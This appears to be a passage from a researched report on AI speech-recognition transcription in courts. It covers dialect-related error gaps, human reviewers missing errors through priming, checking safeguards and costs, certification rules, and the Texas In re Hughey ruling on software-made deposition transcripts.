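Human transcribers, the usual alternative to software, also make more mistakes with unfamiliar dialects. In *Testifying while Black* (2019), Jones and colleagues played recorded sentences in African American English to 27 Philadelphia court reporters. The reporters had to be at least 95 per cent accurate to be certified, but they got 82.9 per cent of the words right and transcribed 59.5 per cent of the sentences without a mistake. In 31 per cent of the transcriptions, errors changed the account of who did what, when or where.

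When the researchers asked the reporters to paraphrase the sentences, they got only about a third right. One speaker said "He don't be in that neighborhood", meaning he isn't usually there, and a reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood".

Certified transcripts probably contain fewer errors than the experiment suggests, because the test sentences came without context and contained many dialect features. In court, a reporter hears a whole story, can ask a witness to repeat an answer, and can check the notes before certifying the transcript. But these safeguards depend on the reporter noticing a problem, and someone who has misunderstood a sentence may be quite confident about it, which is why the poor paraphrases are the more worrying result.

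Courts should compare software with these reporters, because a perfect transcript isn't an option. Suppose software gets 14 per cent of a witness's words wrong, far more than it does for other witnesses, and the available reporter gets 17 per cent wrong. Rejecting the software because of that gap between witnesses would leave this one with a worse first draft. The reporter has a gap too, but nobody has measured it. If the reporter got less than 14 per cent wrong, the software's gap would be a good reason to reject it.

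The published results don't settle whether court reporters or software are more accurate for speakers of African American English today. The reporters' error rate of 17 per cent is about half the 35 per cent that Koenecke and colleagues measured for software, and about twice Qwen3's 8.5 per cent on Fair-Speech, but the three figures come from different recordings. To compare them, someone would have to test reporters and current software on the same testimony. Even if their error rates were equal, there would be a reason to watch the software more closely. Reporters differ, so one reporter's misunderstandings affect only that reporter's cases, but a program that transcribes a dialect poorly will do so in every courtroom that uses it.

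### How an average hides the gap

Take an invented trial day of 50,000 words. One witness, who speaks a dialect that the software handles badly, says 5,000 of them. The error rate is 14 per cent for this witness and 4 per cent for everyone else. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by the number of words:

(45,000 × 0.04 + 5,000 × 0.14) / 50,000 = (1,800 + 700) / 50,000 = 5%

A court that accepts drafts with up to 5 per cent errors would accept this one, even though it has 35 errors per 250 words of the witness's speech and only 10 per 250 words of everyone else's. The witness's speech contains 28 per cent of the errors but makes up only a tenth of the words.

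An update can lower the average error rate while making the witness's transcript less accurate. If the error rate falls to 3 per cent for everyone else but rises to 20 per cent for the witness, the day's transcript has 1,350 + 1,000 = 2,350 errors, or 4.7 per cent. The supplier can truthfully announce an improvement, even though the witness's testimony now has 50 errors a page.

Random checks of whole transcripts won't reliably show whether errors fall more on some speakers. If a witness speaks about a tenth of the words in a day, a random sample of 5,000 words will include only about 500 of theirs. If the report then gives only the total number of errors for all speakers, it won't show whether the witness's words were transcribed less accurately.

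### A test a court could run

The cleanest comparison uses the same room, microphones and task for every speaker. A court could ask volunteers to sit in the witness box, watch a short film of a road accident and answer a lawyer's questions about it, so that they all describe the same events in their own words. This is better than reading aloud because people use less dialect when they read, and the gaps in error rates between groups tend to look smaller. In Metzger and colleagues' tests, some of the latest systems had a gap of 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech.

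Volunteers aren't under the pressure that real witnesses are, so the court should also test recordings of past hearings. It has to compare speakers of similar age and the same gender who gave the same kind of evidence in courtrooms with similar equipment. Otherwise, a gap in error rates between two groups may arise because one includes more police officers with good microphones and the other more frightened teenagers with bad ones.

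The groups should reflect the people who appear in that court. A court in Newcastle needs Newcastle speakers in its test, because it learns little from good results for "British English". Race alone is a crude way to form groups, as the Rochester speakers show. A linguist can measure dialect density in each sample so the court can see whether errors rise with it. Overlapping categories can also mislead. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v3 made about twice as many errors for native English speakers as for native Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the high proportion of Black and Native American speakers among the native English speakers.

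The number of speakers matters more than the number of words. Suppose that error rates within each group typically vary by s percentage points from one speaker to another, and that the court tests k speakers in each of two groups. The measured gap between the groups then has a margin of error of roughly

± 1.96 × √(2s² / k)

With s = 5, four speakers per group give a margin of about 7 points, and the true margin is a little wider because the sample is so small. The court could easily miss a gap of 5 points or find one that doesn't exist. Twenty speakers per group reduce the margin to about 3 points, and 80 reduce it to about 1.5. Recording the same four people for longer hardly helps, because the uncertainty comes from which four people the court chose.

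The court should publish each speaker's error rate, without names, next to the group averages. Harrington and Hughes, in *Automatic speech recognition*, looked at speakers with very similar social and regional backgrounds because software can perform differently even within such a group. A group average would hide the man who accounted for so many of the errors in the Bradford and Leicester recordings, just as the overall average hides the dialect speaker in the invented trial.

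Someone then has to read the errors and mark those that change the meaning. In the Yorkshire experiment, total errors differed by about a sixth and wrong words by about two thirds, so counting only total errors would have missed most of the difference. Whoever types the reference transcripts and marks the errors should know the dialect. Otherwise the reference may contain the same misunderstandings as the draft, or the typist may correct the witness's grammar.

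Court reporters should transcribe the same recordings so that the court can compare their error rates with the software's, in both first drafts and finished transcripts.

Once the court has the recordings and references, it can repeat the test cheaply, and should do so after every software update. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates beforehand. A repeat test is also more precise than the first, because it compares each speaker's result with that speaker's earlier one, so differences between people largely cancel out. The supplier shouldn't be allowed to keep copies of the recordings, because if its developers train the software on them, the next test will show an improvement that other witnesses don't get.

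Before the first test, the court should decide what result would make it refuse the software or limit its use. For example, it could set a limit on errors per page for every group and require a person to type a witness's testimony from scratch if the draft of that testimony exceeds the limit. This would protect the dialect speaker in the invented trial, and the court could still use the draft for the other 45,000 words.

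### Which remedies have measured effects

Developers can train a model on more varied speech, adapt an existing model to particular accents, or build a larger one. Courts can employ reviewers who know the dialect. Researchers recommend most of these steps far more often than they measure their effects.

*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* provides the clearest measurement of a fix for unequal error rates. It reports that changes to an audio model reduced errors for every accent group in a collection of real speech. The error rate fell from 28.7 to 23.5 per cent for the worst group and from 16.1 to 14.9 per cent for the best, which cut the gap by about a third, from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points. But the test used a research model with a simple transcription component, and an error rate of 23.5 per cent is far too high for a court draft. A commercial system that starts with fewer errors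 may gain less.

A larger model doesn't always make fewer errors for every group of speakers. In the 2026 tests, the error rate for Black speakers on Fair-Speech fell from 18.6 per cent with the smallest Whisper model to 10.2 per cent with the largest, while the rate for white speakers fell only from 10.5 to 9.4 per cent. For Indian accents on Common Voice, the rate rose from 17.6 per cent with the smallest Whisper model to 19.0 per cent with the largest. The larger Qwen3 model made fewer errors than the smaller one for both Black speakers and Indian accents. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the dropped consonants and missing verbs on accuracy didn't consistently shrink.

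More varied training data is the obvious remedy, since African American English makes up at most 0.18 per cent of the documents in the open text collections that Mojarad and Tang cite. Wassink found that dialect features were behind at least a fifth of errors, which gives a rough idea of how many errors such data could prevent, but the finding is not a test of whether it would prevent them. Even balanced data may not be enough. In an Irish-language experiment that Mojarad and Tang describe, developers trained a system on equal amounts of each dialect, and it still did better on some dialects than on others.

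None of these studies measured how reviewers who know the dialect affect the gap. The Philadelphia results make it plausible that such reviewers would help, because a reviewer who misunderstands a sentence can't be relied on to correct it. A court could test this by giving the same drafts to reviewers who know the dialect and reviewers who don't, then counting the errors each group leaves in.

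## Checking a machine draft before it is certified

A person has to check a machine draft against the recording before anyone certifies it. Reviewers miss errors even when the sound is good, and wrong words that fit the sentence are especially hard to spot. The court in Lawrence County, Ohio, estimates that software has roughly halved the time its reporter needs to finish a transcript, but that estimate does not measure how many errors are left.

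### From the recording to the corrected draft

Judge Andrew Ballard looked for software because his reporter, Tina Riedel, was getting more transcript requests than she could handle. She has 40 days to deliver a transcript for an appeal, with up to two 40-day extensions. One recent request covered eight pre-trial hearings and a trial over four years. Ballard told Court News Ohio that the software is "nowhere close to attaining the level of accuracy for a certified record", so Riedel checks every draft in full.

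The steps below combine her method with precautions that follow from the errors researchers have found.

1. **Secure the audio.** Keep the original recording unchanged and work from a copy. Confirm that it covers the whole hearing and that every microphone's channel plays.
2. **Generate the draft.** Choose the verbatim setting, because a clean-up setting can delete a witness's self-corrections. Save the raw output before anyone edits it.
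3. **Read the draft against the full recording.** Riedel reads while she listens, and slows down or replays the audio where she needs to. Playing only the passages that look doubtful isn't enough, because skipped speech leaves nothing on the page to look doubtful.
4. **Fix speakers, names and legal terms.** Riedel attends the hearings, so she has seen who spoke. A contractor who was not there needs the operator's notes, and anyone can check names and statutes against the case file.
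5. **Mark what nobody can make out.** Replace the software's guess with "inaudible" and the time in the recording, so that a later reader knows where to listen.
6. **Log the changes.** Record the software, its version and settings, who checked the draft and which passages they retyped or could not resolve.

Good microphones help with several of these steps. Ballard's courtroom has microphones at the bench and the witness box, and flat ones on both lawyers' tables and at the jury box. Riedel can isolate the sound from a single microphone, which lets her pick up words she would otherwise have missed.

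In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, the software's time markers were wrong in several places. Many transcript-editing programs use such markers to play the audio for the word a reviewer clicks on, so the reviewer may hear the wrong part of the recording. The software also put a question mark in the middle of a sentence. Punctuation errors can change the meaning of testimony, for example by turning the answer "He agreed." into the question "He agreed?"

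If someone later disputes a word, the log and the raw draft together show whether it came from the software or the reviewer. KYCRA, a court reporters' association with an interest in limiting such software, lists traceability among its concerns about AI in legal proceedings. Keeping a log partly addresses that concern and takes little effort.

Other courts have published less about how they check drafts. Ireland's Courts Service tells users of its search tool to check the text against the original audio before relying on it, according to TheStory.ie. The service doesn't intend the tool to replace its outside transcription companies. In England and Wales, Sackman has promised safeguards that will include a way for the parties to challenge errors, but her answer to Parliament did not explain how it would work, according to Solicitor News.

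### How reading a draft changes what people hear

When someone checks a transcript by reading along with the audio, the text can influence what they hear, an effect psychologists call priming. The brain fills in unclear speech with what it expects, and the transcript creates an expectation. The listener usually doesn't notice this and feels that the words are in the sound.

The best-known demonstration uses a 1994 emergency call from New Zealand, in which David Bain reported that he had found his family murdered. A court later convicted him of the killings. When a police officer digitised the call for Bain's 2009 retrial, he thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that he was wrong, though they disagreed about what the sounds were. The court had the four seconds cut from the recording, and the jury acquitted Bain.

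Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played a 15-second extract of the call to 50 students at the Australian National University, most of whom were taking a course in forensic linguistics. The students first listened without any suggestion and typed any words they heard in the unclear section. They then listened twice more, each time with a note that some people thought they heard a particular phrase. Half saw "I shot the prick" first and "I can't breathe" second, and the other half saw them in reverse. They could replay the audio as often as they liked.

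Nobody heard "I shot the prick" unprompted, but about half of each group accepted the phrase once the researchers suggested it. In the group that saw this phrase first, nearly all who accepted it said they were confident in what they had heard, and all but one of them changed their minds again when the next phrase appeared.

"I can't breathe" is a more plausible reading of the sounds than "I shot the prick", although it may also be wrong. Of the 25 students who were shown "I shot the prick" first, nine had heard "I can't breathe" unprompted, but only four still chose it after reading the suggested phrase. Across both groups, the number of students who heard no words fell from 19 to seven after a single suggestion.

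The experiment probably overstates how many students heard the phrase, because they were asked whether the speaker "might have said" it, and a cautious student could answer yes without hearing anything new. But a larger 2011 experiment with 190 people supports the same conclusion. Its participants heard the full call, learned about the murders and gave a verdict. Many accepted the officer's phrase after reading it and kept hearing it even after they saw evidence against it, and it affected their verdicts. Fraser's *Assisting listeners to hear words that aren't there* (2018) uses audio from another murder trial, where a phrase in the police transcript had helped to secure a guilty verdict. Earlier research had found that the phrase was inaccurate and strongly primed listeners.

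These recordings are much less clear than most courtroom audio. Priming should be weaker when a witness speaks plainly into a microphone, because the words are easier to make out. The results apply best to mumbled answers and voices far from a microphone. Software often guesses at such passages, and a reviewer who reads the guess first may well hear those words in the audio.

A court reviewer is in one respect worse off than the students, who heard the sounds before they saw any suggestion. The reviewer normally sees the draft first and also knows the case. That knowledge, when it is right, helps with details such as a street name, but it can also make a wrong, incriminating word sound natural.

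### Why careful reviewers miss errors

Even experts checking a transcript against clear audio can miss errors. Harrington and colleagues needed several drafts of each reference transcript to find the errors they had missed in their first rounds, and they concluded that their training in phonetics had not necessarily protected them from priming.

In a pilot study by Harrington and Tompkinson, people corrected machine transcripts of interviews. Although the audio was good, the reviewers did not consistently find all the errors. Fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns, which is worrying because software gets pronouns wrong so often.

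A reviewer reading the draft can miss a wrong word that fits the sentence. Listening to the recording won't expose every error either, because some wrong words or phrases sound exactly like the right ones. The software made 38 errors of this kind, such as "breaks" for "brakes", and a reviewer can catch them only by checking the spelling.

People also tend to check less carefully when they trust the machine. Harrington and colleagues cite a commentary on software that drafts doctors' notes, which warns that reviews can become superficial once the drafts seem good enough. The warning comes from another profession and is not based on measurements of court reviewers, but it plausibly applies to them too. A reviewer may start to skim after three clean pages, without the frequent mistakes that would keep them alert.

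Better software could produce a worse final transcript if reviewers check its drafts less carefully. In an invented example, a draft has a 4 per cent error rate and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors, which leaves a final rate of 0.4 per cent. If an update halves the draft's error rate to 2 per cent but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 75 per cent of the errors, the final rate rises to 0.5 per cent. A court can test for this effect by measuring the error rate in final transcripts before and after an update.

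### What a 90 per cent catch rate leaves behind

The share of errors that remains after a check is easy to calculate:

final error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In the invented trial day used earlier, one dialect speaker says 5,000 words with a 14 per cent error rate and everyone else says 45,000 words with a 4 per cent error rate. The draft has 700 errors in the dialect speaker's words and 1,800 in the rest. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors in each group leaves 70 and 180, or 250 errors in 50,000 words. The transcript is then 99.5 per cent accurate, which meets the English contract standard.

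The dialect speaker's words still have an error rate of 1.4 per cent, or three and a half errors a page, compared with 0.4 per cent, or one error a page, for everyone else. Checking every speaker's words equally carefully reduces the number of errors but does not change the ratio between speakers.

The catch rate may also be lower for the dialect speaker, because a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect can't easily tell that a sentence was transcribed incorrectly. The table shows the effect of different catch rates.

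| Errors caught, other speakers | Errors caught, dialect speaker | Final error rate, other speakers | Final error rate, dialect speaker | Final error rate, whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.64% |
| 92% | 85% | 0.32% | 2.1% | 0.498% |
| 90% | 96.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.41% |

In the third row, the transcript passes even though the error rate for the dialect speaker's words is more than six times the rate for everyone else's. To bring this witness's words to 99.5 per cent accuracy, the reviewer would have to catch about 96.5 per cent of the errors in them.

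An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors remain. If the trial day's 2,500 errors occurred in the same proportions as those in Harrington and colleagues' recordings, about 390 would be substitutions that look right, sound right and change the meaning. If the reviewer caught all the other errors but only half of these, about 195 would remain, all of them changing what somebody said. The transcript would still be 99.6 per cent accurate and would easily meet the standard.

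The 90 per cent catch rate is an assumption. The pilot study suggests that the true rate is much lower for errors in names and pronouns, and it is presumably higher for obvious nonsense. A court would need to measure its own rate to know it.

### Comparing the safeguards

Listening to the audio before reading the draft deals directly with priming, but only if the court does it properly. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, students listened first and typed what they heard, but a suggestion a few minutes later changed many of their minds. It is therefore safer to have someone who hasn't seen the draft type the passage, and to keep that version, than to have the reviewer listen, read the draft and decide which version sounds better. If the typed version differs from the draft and replaying the audio doesn't settle the matter, the court should mark the passage as unclear in the transcript.

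Doing this for a whole hearing amounts to typing it from scratch, but it is practical for a short selection. Fifteen minutes of difficult speech would take 1 to 2.5 hours, at the usual four to ten times the length of the audio. The best passages to check are faint answers, disputed admissions and places where people talk over each other.

Riedel's habit of retyping rapid exchanges from the audio should also reduce priming, but it can't eliminate priming because she has presumably read some of the draft before she starts retyping.

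**Flagging low-confidence words** takes less work. Speech recognition systems calculate a probability for each word, and many products can highlight words below a threshold for the reviewer. But the probability depends partly on how well a word fits the sentence, so a mistake that reads naturally can still get a high probability. Skipped speech can't be flagged because the draft has no word to highlight.

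Highlighting may also make reviewers pay less attention to the words that aren't flagged. Suppose the flags cover 70 per cent of the trial day's 2,500 errors, and the reviewer corrects all of those but checks nothing else. That leaves 750 errors, an error rate of 1.5 per cent, or three times the contract limit. Flags make sense as an addition to a full check. Barański and colleagues also got poor results with detectors of invented text, which is another reason not to depend on automatic warnings.

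Two reviewers are likely to miss some of the same errors, such as a plausible but wrong pronoun, because they read similar text while listening to the same audio. If each independently caught 90 per cent of errors, the trial day's 2,500 errors would fall to 250 and then to 25. If the second reviewer caught only half of what the first left, 125 would remain. Harrington and colleagues' experience, with three linguists checking in turn, supports the less optimistic assumption. A second reviewer adds more by typing selected passages without seeing the draft, or by bringing knowledge the first one lacks, such as familiarity with a witness's dialect.

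A court can find errors that read naturally, and that a person would overlook, by running the recording through another developer's software and comparing the two drafts. Where one has "both of us" and the other "both of you", someone checks the audio. The comparison can also reveal skipped speech if only one system skipped it. Two products built on the same model are a poor choice because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Even unrelated systems may both fail on a bad recording or an unfamiliar dialect.

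Showing a reviewer both drafts side by side may not stop a wrong phrase from influencing what they hear. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, people accepted the plausible alternative "I can't breathe" in 21 of 25 cases when they read it first, but in only 17 of 25 when they had already read the wrong phrase, "I shot the prick". An editor program could instead mark where the drafts differ, play the audio and ask the reviewer to type what they hear before it reveals either draft.

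**Spot audits** don't repair the rest of a transcript, but they are the only one of these safeguards that shows how well the others work. Someone types randomly chosen passages from the audio without seeing any draft. The court then scores both the raw draft and the final transcript against that text:

catch rate = 1 − (errors in the final transcript / errors in the raw draft)

With 250 errors in the raw passages and 25 in the final ones, the catch rate is 90 per cent. This is a net rate, because reviewers sometimes introduce errors of their own. If errors were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, but errors cluster, so the actual margin is wider. The court should sample extra passages from speakers whose drafts have many errors.

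For most hearings, a sensible minimum seems to be one full check of the draft while listening to the audio, plus regular spot audits. When a case depends on particular answers, the court should also pay someone to type those answers without seeing the draft. Comparing the draft with one from a second system is worth trying when the audio is good enough that the two will differ in only a few places, but the value of this for court transcripts has not yet been tested.

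### How long checking takes

The trial day's 50,000 words take about five hours to say at 167 words a minute. Typing them from the recording would take 20 to 50 hours. The time for checking a draft depends mainly on how often the reviewer plays the recording and how many corrections the draft needs:

checking time = (length of audio × number of full listens) + (corrections × time per correction)

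The calculations below assume that the reviewer corrects 90 per cent of the errors. The time per correction includes replaying the passage.

| Error rate of the draft | Full listens | Time per correction | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10 seconds | 11¼ hours |
| 5% | 2 | 10 seconds | 16¼ hours |
| 5% | 2 | 20 seconds | 22½ hours |
| 10% | 2 | 20 seconds | 35 hours |

All four save time compared with a slow typist, but the last two take longer than a fast typist who needs only 20 hours to type from scratch. A court with poor audio and an experienced typist could therefore lose time by buying the software and checking its drafts properly.

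Riedel and Ballard's estimate of a saving of about half is believable on these figures. It covers the whole job, including listening to the full audio and retyping the worst passages. But they report neither a timed comparison nor a count of the remaining errors, and the estimate would be the same even if the faster transcripts had more errors. To show that the saving remains when drafts are properly checked, the court would have to time both methods on similar hearings and have someone score the finished transcripts.

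Larger claims of time saved come from a different kind of work. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that Justice Transcribe could save probation officers 450,000 hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*. The officers use it for meeting notes, which don't have to record every word. Harrington and colleagues also cite a 2026 evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, which found reports that speech technology doesn't always raise productivity and can add work, because staff have to check and correct the output.

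The National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, has studied the benefits and risks of AI transcription. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) describes the technology as a promising tool for making transcripts more available. Courts that use the study to plan staffing should look above all for the hours of checking per hour of audio and the number of errors left after the check.

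The software costs little. In 2024 Amazon charged 2.4 US cents a minute, according to Garneau and Bolduc, which comes to about $7 for a five-hour day. Nearly all the cost of a machine-assisted transcript is therefore the reviewer's time, and cutting that time is the easiest way to save money.

The way courts pay reviewers can make this temptation worse. Quebec's court reporters earn a fixed amount per unit of work, so Garneau and Bolduc expect them to keep any savings from the software. A reporter paid this way also earns more per hour by checking faster. Garneau and Bolduc, one of whom works for a court reporting firm, want at least part of the savings to fund training and professional supervision. They also expect copyists, who type recordings for Quebec's reporters, to lose work, and warn of a later shortage of people skilled enough to check the drafts. A court could reduce the risks of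 rushed checking and a skills shortage by paying for checking by the hour of audio, auditing the results and continuing to train some people to transcribe without a draft.

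## Certifying a transcript that software drafted

After the final corrections, someone signs a certificate taking responsibility for the whole transcript, including the words that software generated. The signer may be a court reporter who attended the hearing or a contractor who has never been in the courtroom. American courts generally presume the transcript is correct in either case, so a lawyer deciding how far to trust it needs to know what the signer had grounds to certify.

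### What the signer vouches for

Anyone who certifies a transcript claims that it is a true and complete account and that they have a basis for knowing this. A court reporter who attended the hearing knows what the witness said, but someone working from a recording knows only what it captured, which may leave out a nod or anything said while a microphone was off.

Texas uses different certification forms depending on how a transcript was made. Under the Texas Judicial Branch's 2010 *Uniform Format Manual*, a reporter who took down a hearing certifies each volume they produced. A reporter who works from a colleague's notes signs a second form, and one who transcribes a recording signs a third. Court-approved transcribers who aren't court reporters can also use the recording form.

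The manual also requires a true account to keep grammatical mistakes, changes of thought and misstatements as spoken, and to include testimony that the judge has ordered struck. A Texas reporter who used a product's clean-up setting and didn't restore the witness's false starts would therefore be certifying an inaccurate transcript, even if the witness had said every word in it.

Arizona Revised Statutes § 41-324 also requires a court reporter to attest, on the certificate page, to having administered an oath or affirmation to each witness. A transcriber who first opened the recording three weeks after the testimony can't truthfully attest to this. At most, the transcriber can state that the recording includes the oath.

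| Signer | Basis for the transcript | What the signer can't vouch for at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter who took down the hearing | Heard it in the room and took notes | Very little, apart from unnoticed mishearings |
| Reporter using a colleague's notes | Read the notes | Whether the notes match what people said |
| Transcriber typing from a recording | Heard the recording | Gestures, and speech that no microphone picked up |
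| Transcriber correcting a software draft | Heard as much of the recording as they played | The same, plus every passage they didn't play |

The case in the last row is the dangerous one, because a transcriber who plays only the passages the software flagged and then signs the ordinary form for a recording is vouching for speech they never heard.

Tina Riedel, the Ohio reporter who corrects software drafts of hearings she has attended, doesn't fit neatly into any row. Attending helps her identify speakers and note gestures, but she takes the wording from the draft and the recording. An honest certificate for her transcripts would include all of this, and none of the three Texas forms was designed to do so.

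Texas also has a certificate for the recording itself. A court employee who records a hearing electronically certifies each copy of the audio and a log of who spoke and when each event took place. Under the manual, the official record for an appeal consists of the certified recordings and logs, along with any exhibits the parties choose, so the judges can listen to the hearing as well as read someone's account of it.

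### Who may sign in Arizona

In Arizona, only an "authorized transcriber" can prepare and certify a transcript for use in court. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Rule 30* gives that status to certified reporters, to court employees whose official duties include preparing transcripts, and to any person or transcription service under contract with an Arizona court. A company can therefore qualify, whereas Title 28 refers to the reporter or another designated individual.

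Rule 30 doesn't mention software, but it requires the authorized transcriber to prepare the transcript as well as certify it. A person who has corrected a draft against the full audio can fairly claim to have prepared it. A company that adds a signature to a program's raw output would find that much harder to claim, though the rule's wording leaves some room for argument.

Arizona's courts, like federal courts, presume a transcript is correct once an authorized transcriber has certified it. The presumption is equally strong whether the transcriber attended the proceeding or worked from a recording, and it doesn't depend on how carefully anyone checked the draft.

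The rule still requires courts to use a reporter for grand jury proceedings and for first-degree murder cases, unless the state declines to seek the death penalty. In other criminal trials and hearings, either side can have a certified reporter by asking in writing at least five court days ahead, if one is available.

For hearings where the judge has a choice, a comment on the rule lists factors to consider, including witnesses who aren't native English speakers, difficult terminology and the likelihood that someone will order a transcript. The first two are known sources of error in speech recognition, so a court that follows the comment will tend to assign human reporters to the hearings that software handles worst. A party that gives five days' written notice and pays for the transcript can also bring its own certified reporter to a hearing that the court would otherwise only record. The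 judge swears that reporter in on the record.

In July 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 1-603* (2026) replaced the names of grand jurors with numbers in the state's transcript procedures and left every other provision unchanged. Leaving the rest unchanged isn't much evidence of what the court thinks about software, because the chief justice used a procedure for technical changes that skips the usual round of comments.

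People with cases in Phoenix and its suburbs already receive machine text. The Maricopa County Justice Courts' *The Justice Courts of Maricopa County, Arizona* explains that recordings come with searchable, AI-generated text, but warns that this is no substitute for an official transcript, which has to come from an approved transcription company. The comment on Rule 30 is stricter and bars people from referring to an unofficial transcript in any court proceeding. A litigant can use the machine text to find an important answer, but has to pay an authorized transcriber for an official version before showing that answer to a judge.

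### Live text and the federal rules

Court reporters and software can both put live text on the judge's and lawyers' screens. In US federal courts, neither the reporter's live text nor the software's is official, because nobody has certified it.

Texas has more explicit rules on live text. A reporter may not certify an unedited draft and must label it as unedited. Nobody may cite the draft to contradict the certified transcript. That ban is sensible for a reporter's live text, which contains slips that the reporter later fixes. Courts that applied it to software drafts would lose little if they kept the recording, which is better evidence of what the witness said than either text.

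The National Court Reporters Association argues that federal rules already favour the reporter who was present. It cites Rule 80 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a party may prove earlier testimony with a transcript "certified by the person who reported it". According to the association, a transcript of a digital recording does not comply if anyone other than the person who made the recording prepared it.

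That seems to misread Rule 80, which offers one way to prove testimony that a stenographer took down. The rule doesn't mention recordings, and Title 28 expressly allows both sound recording and certification by a designated individual who isn't a reporter.

### England and Wales, Quebec and India

In England and Wales, responsibility for a transcript's accuracy depends more on the transcription companies' contracts than on personal licences. If the courts service starts producing transcripts itself with Justice Transcribe, there will be no outside company to penalise, and it will need another way to hold someone responsible for errors.

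Quebec's court reporters already rely on drafts typed by the copyists whom Garneau and Bolduc describe. If software did the typing instead, the reporter would presumably remain responsible for the transcript, and would have to watch for places where the software had guessed but a copyist would have left a gap.

Indian law generally requires testimony in criminal courts to be read over to the witness, who can object to mistakes, and signed by the presiding judge. In Kerala, where trial courts must record testimony with Adalat.AI, the witness and judge can therefore correct the software's errors while they still remember what was said. They may still miss a plausible wrong word, especially if the reading is hurried or the witness is reluctant to contradict a judge.

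### In re Hughey

On 4 December 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas decided whether a lawyer can use a deposition transcript that no certified reporter prepared. Patrick Hughey had sued Reddico Construction for wrongful termination. His lawyer gave notice that he would record the deposition of a company representative, Ms Redd, without a stenographer and use Skribe.ai, a company that turns video into text.

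Texas's rules of procedure allow this. According to vLex's *Oral Depositions*, which reproduces them, the side that chooses such a recording must make sure it is intelligible, accurate and trustworthy. The other side can add its own recording method, normally at its own expense, so Reddico could have brought a stenographer but didn't.

Hughey's lawyer recorded the session on Zoom on 29 January 2025. A notary swore in Redd and announced that the parties had agreed to Skribe's terms of service. Skribe then produced a transcript using speech-to-text software, with help from a human transcriptionist who was not a certified shorthand reporter. Redd read the transcript, made some corrections and certified that it was accurate. The company she represented as a witness later objected to it.

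Reddico objected when Hughey's lawyer arranged three more depositions in the same way. It relied on a Texas statute under which, with some exceptions, "all depositions conducted in this state must be reported by a ...". On 1 April 2025, the trial court cancelled the depositions set for late March and ordered that the Skribe transcript "is struck and may not be used".

Hughey asked the Court of Appeals, Ninth District of Texas, for a writ of mandamus, an order that would make the trial judge undo the decision before the case went any further. The court refused in *In Re Patrick Hughey v. the State of Texas* (2025), noting that Hughey could still play the video to the jury and that he had two months before the trial to have a certified reporter transcribe it.

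At the Supreme Court's hearing in October 2026, the justices seemed reluctant to ban the software outright and pointed to several safeguards for accuracy, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Seem Hesitant To Ban AI Deposition Transcripts*. Two months later they ruled for Hughey. Chief Justice Blacklock wrote in *In re Patrick Hughey* that Texas law neither requires nor prohibits any particular method of transcribing a deposition recorded without a stenographer. Lawyers may turn the recording into text by "any reliable means of their choosing".

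The statute was Reddico's best argument, but read literally, it would also rule out depositions recorded only on video, which Reddico accepted were lawful. Reddico wanted the statute to apply only to the written transcript. Hughey instead cited a rule of procedure that lets a party use a transcript of such a video recording to the same extent as a stenographer's deposition.

The court had dealt with a similar dispute decades earlier. In *Burr v. Shannon* (Pope, 1980), a tenant suing her landlord wanted to tape-record his deposition, and the trial judge required a certified court reporter if she meant to use it at trial. The Supreme Court sided with the tenant. Greg Abbott, as the state's attorney general, later advised in official opinion *GA-0928* that a party, the party's lawyer or a full-time employee of either may record a deposition solely by non-stenographic means. Hughey's lawyer,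 who recorded the Zoom call himself, fits that description.

The court of appeals had thought Hughey didn't need urgent help. Blacklock disagreed, because if Hughey had obeyed the order and paid for new transcripts, he would have had nothing left to appeal. Blacklock's court granted the writ conditionally, which in Texas means the writ will issue only if the trial judge doesn't comply.

An opponent can challenge a software-made transcript, but must show that the method or the transcript itself is unreliable, not just that software was used. If the opponent shows good cause, the trial court can order a certified reporter to transcribe the recording again. Lawyers who intentionally or recklessly use a materially wrong transcript face severe sanctions.

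The court did not decide whether Skribe's software is accurate. Reddico did not claim in its motion or reply that the transcript contained mistakes, so no judge had any alleged errors to examine, and Blacklock left any such complaints to the trial court. *Hughey* is therefore not proof that a vendor's product is reliable, and a buyer would need error rates to judge that.

The decision also applies only to depositions. It does not allow software-generated text to replace the official record of a Texas court hearing, and the state's rules on who prepares and certifies that record still apply.

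The burden of proof is the part of the ruling that affects opposing lawyers most in practice. They can hardly show that a transcript is unreliable without comparing it with the recording, and a seven-hour deposition takes at least seven hours to play. Spot-checking passages will expose a bad transcript fairly quickly, but finding a single wrong pronoun that hurts a client may take the full seven hours.

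### Should the law require a licensed reporter?

In *Hughey*, the Texas court received briefs or letters from court reporting firms, associations of trial and employment lawyers, and reporters' associations, including the National Court Reporters Association and AAERT, which represents digital reporters. The dispute behind the case is much wider than depositions, because most of the arguments for requiring a licensed reporter also apply to court hearings.

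The National Court Reporters Association treats being in the room and holding a licence as one qualification, though a person can hold a licence without having been in the room. It describes reporters as witnesses who certify from firsthand knowledge, guarantee the chain of custody (a documented history of who has held the record) and answer to a regulator. But under the trial court's order in *Hughey*, a certified reporter hired to transcribe the video would have known no more about what happened in the room than Skribe's transcriptionist did. The licence would still have added some value through training and a regulator's oversight.

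Having a reporter present does prevent some serious failures. The association describes the experience of Melissa Buchman, a family lawyer who lost a domestic violence case after a digital recording of a remote deposition failed to capture 55 pages of testimony. A reporter on the call would very probably have noticed the problem, while a licensed transcriber who received the recording afterwards could not have recovered the missing testimony.

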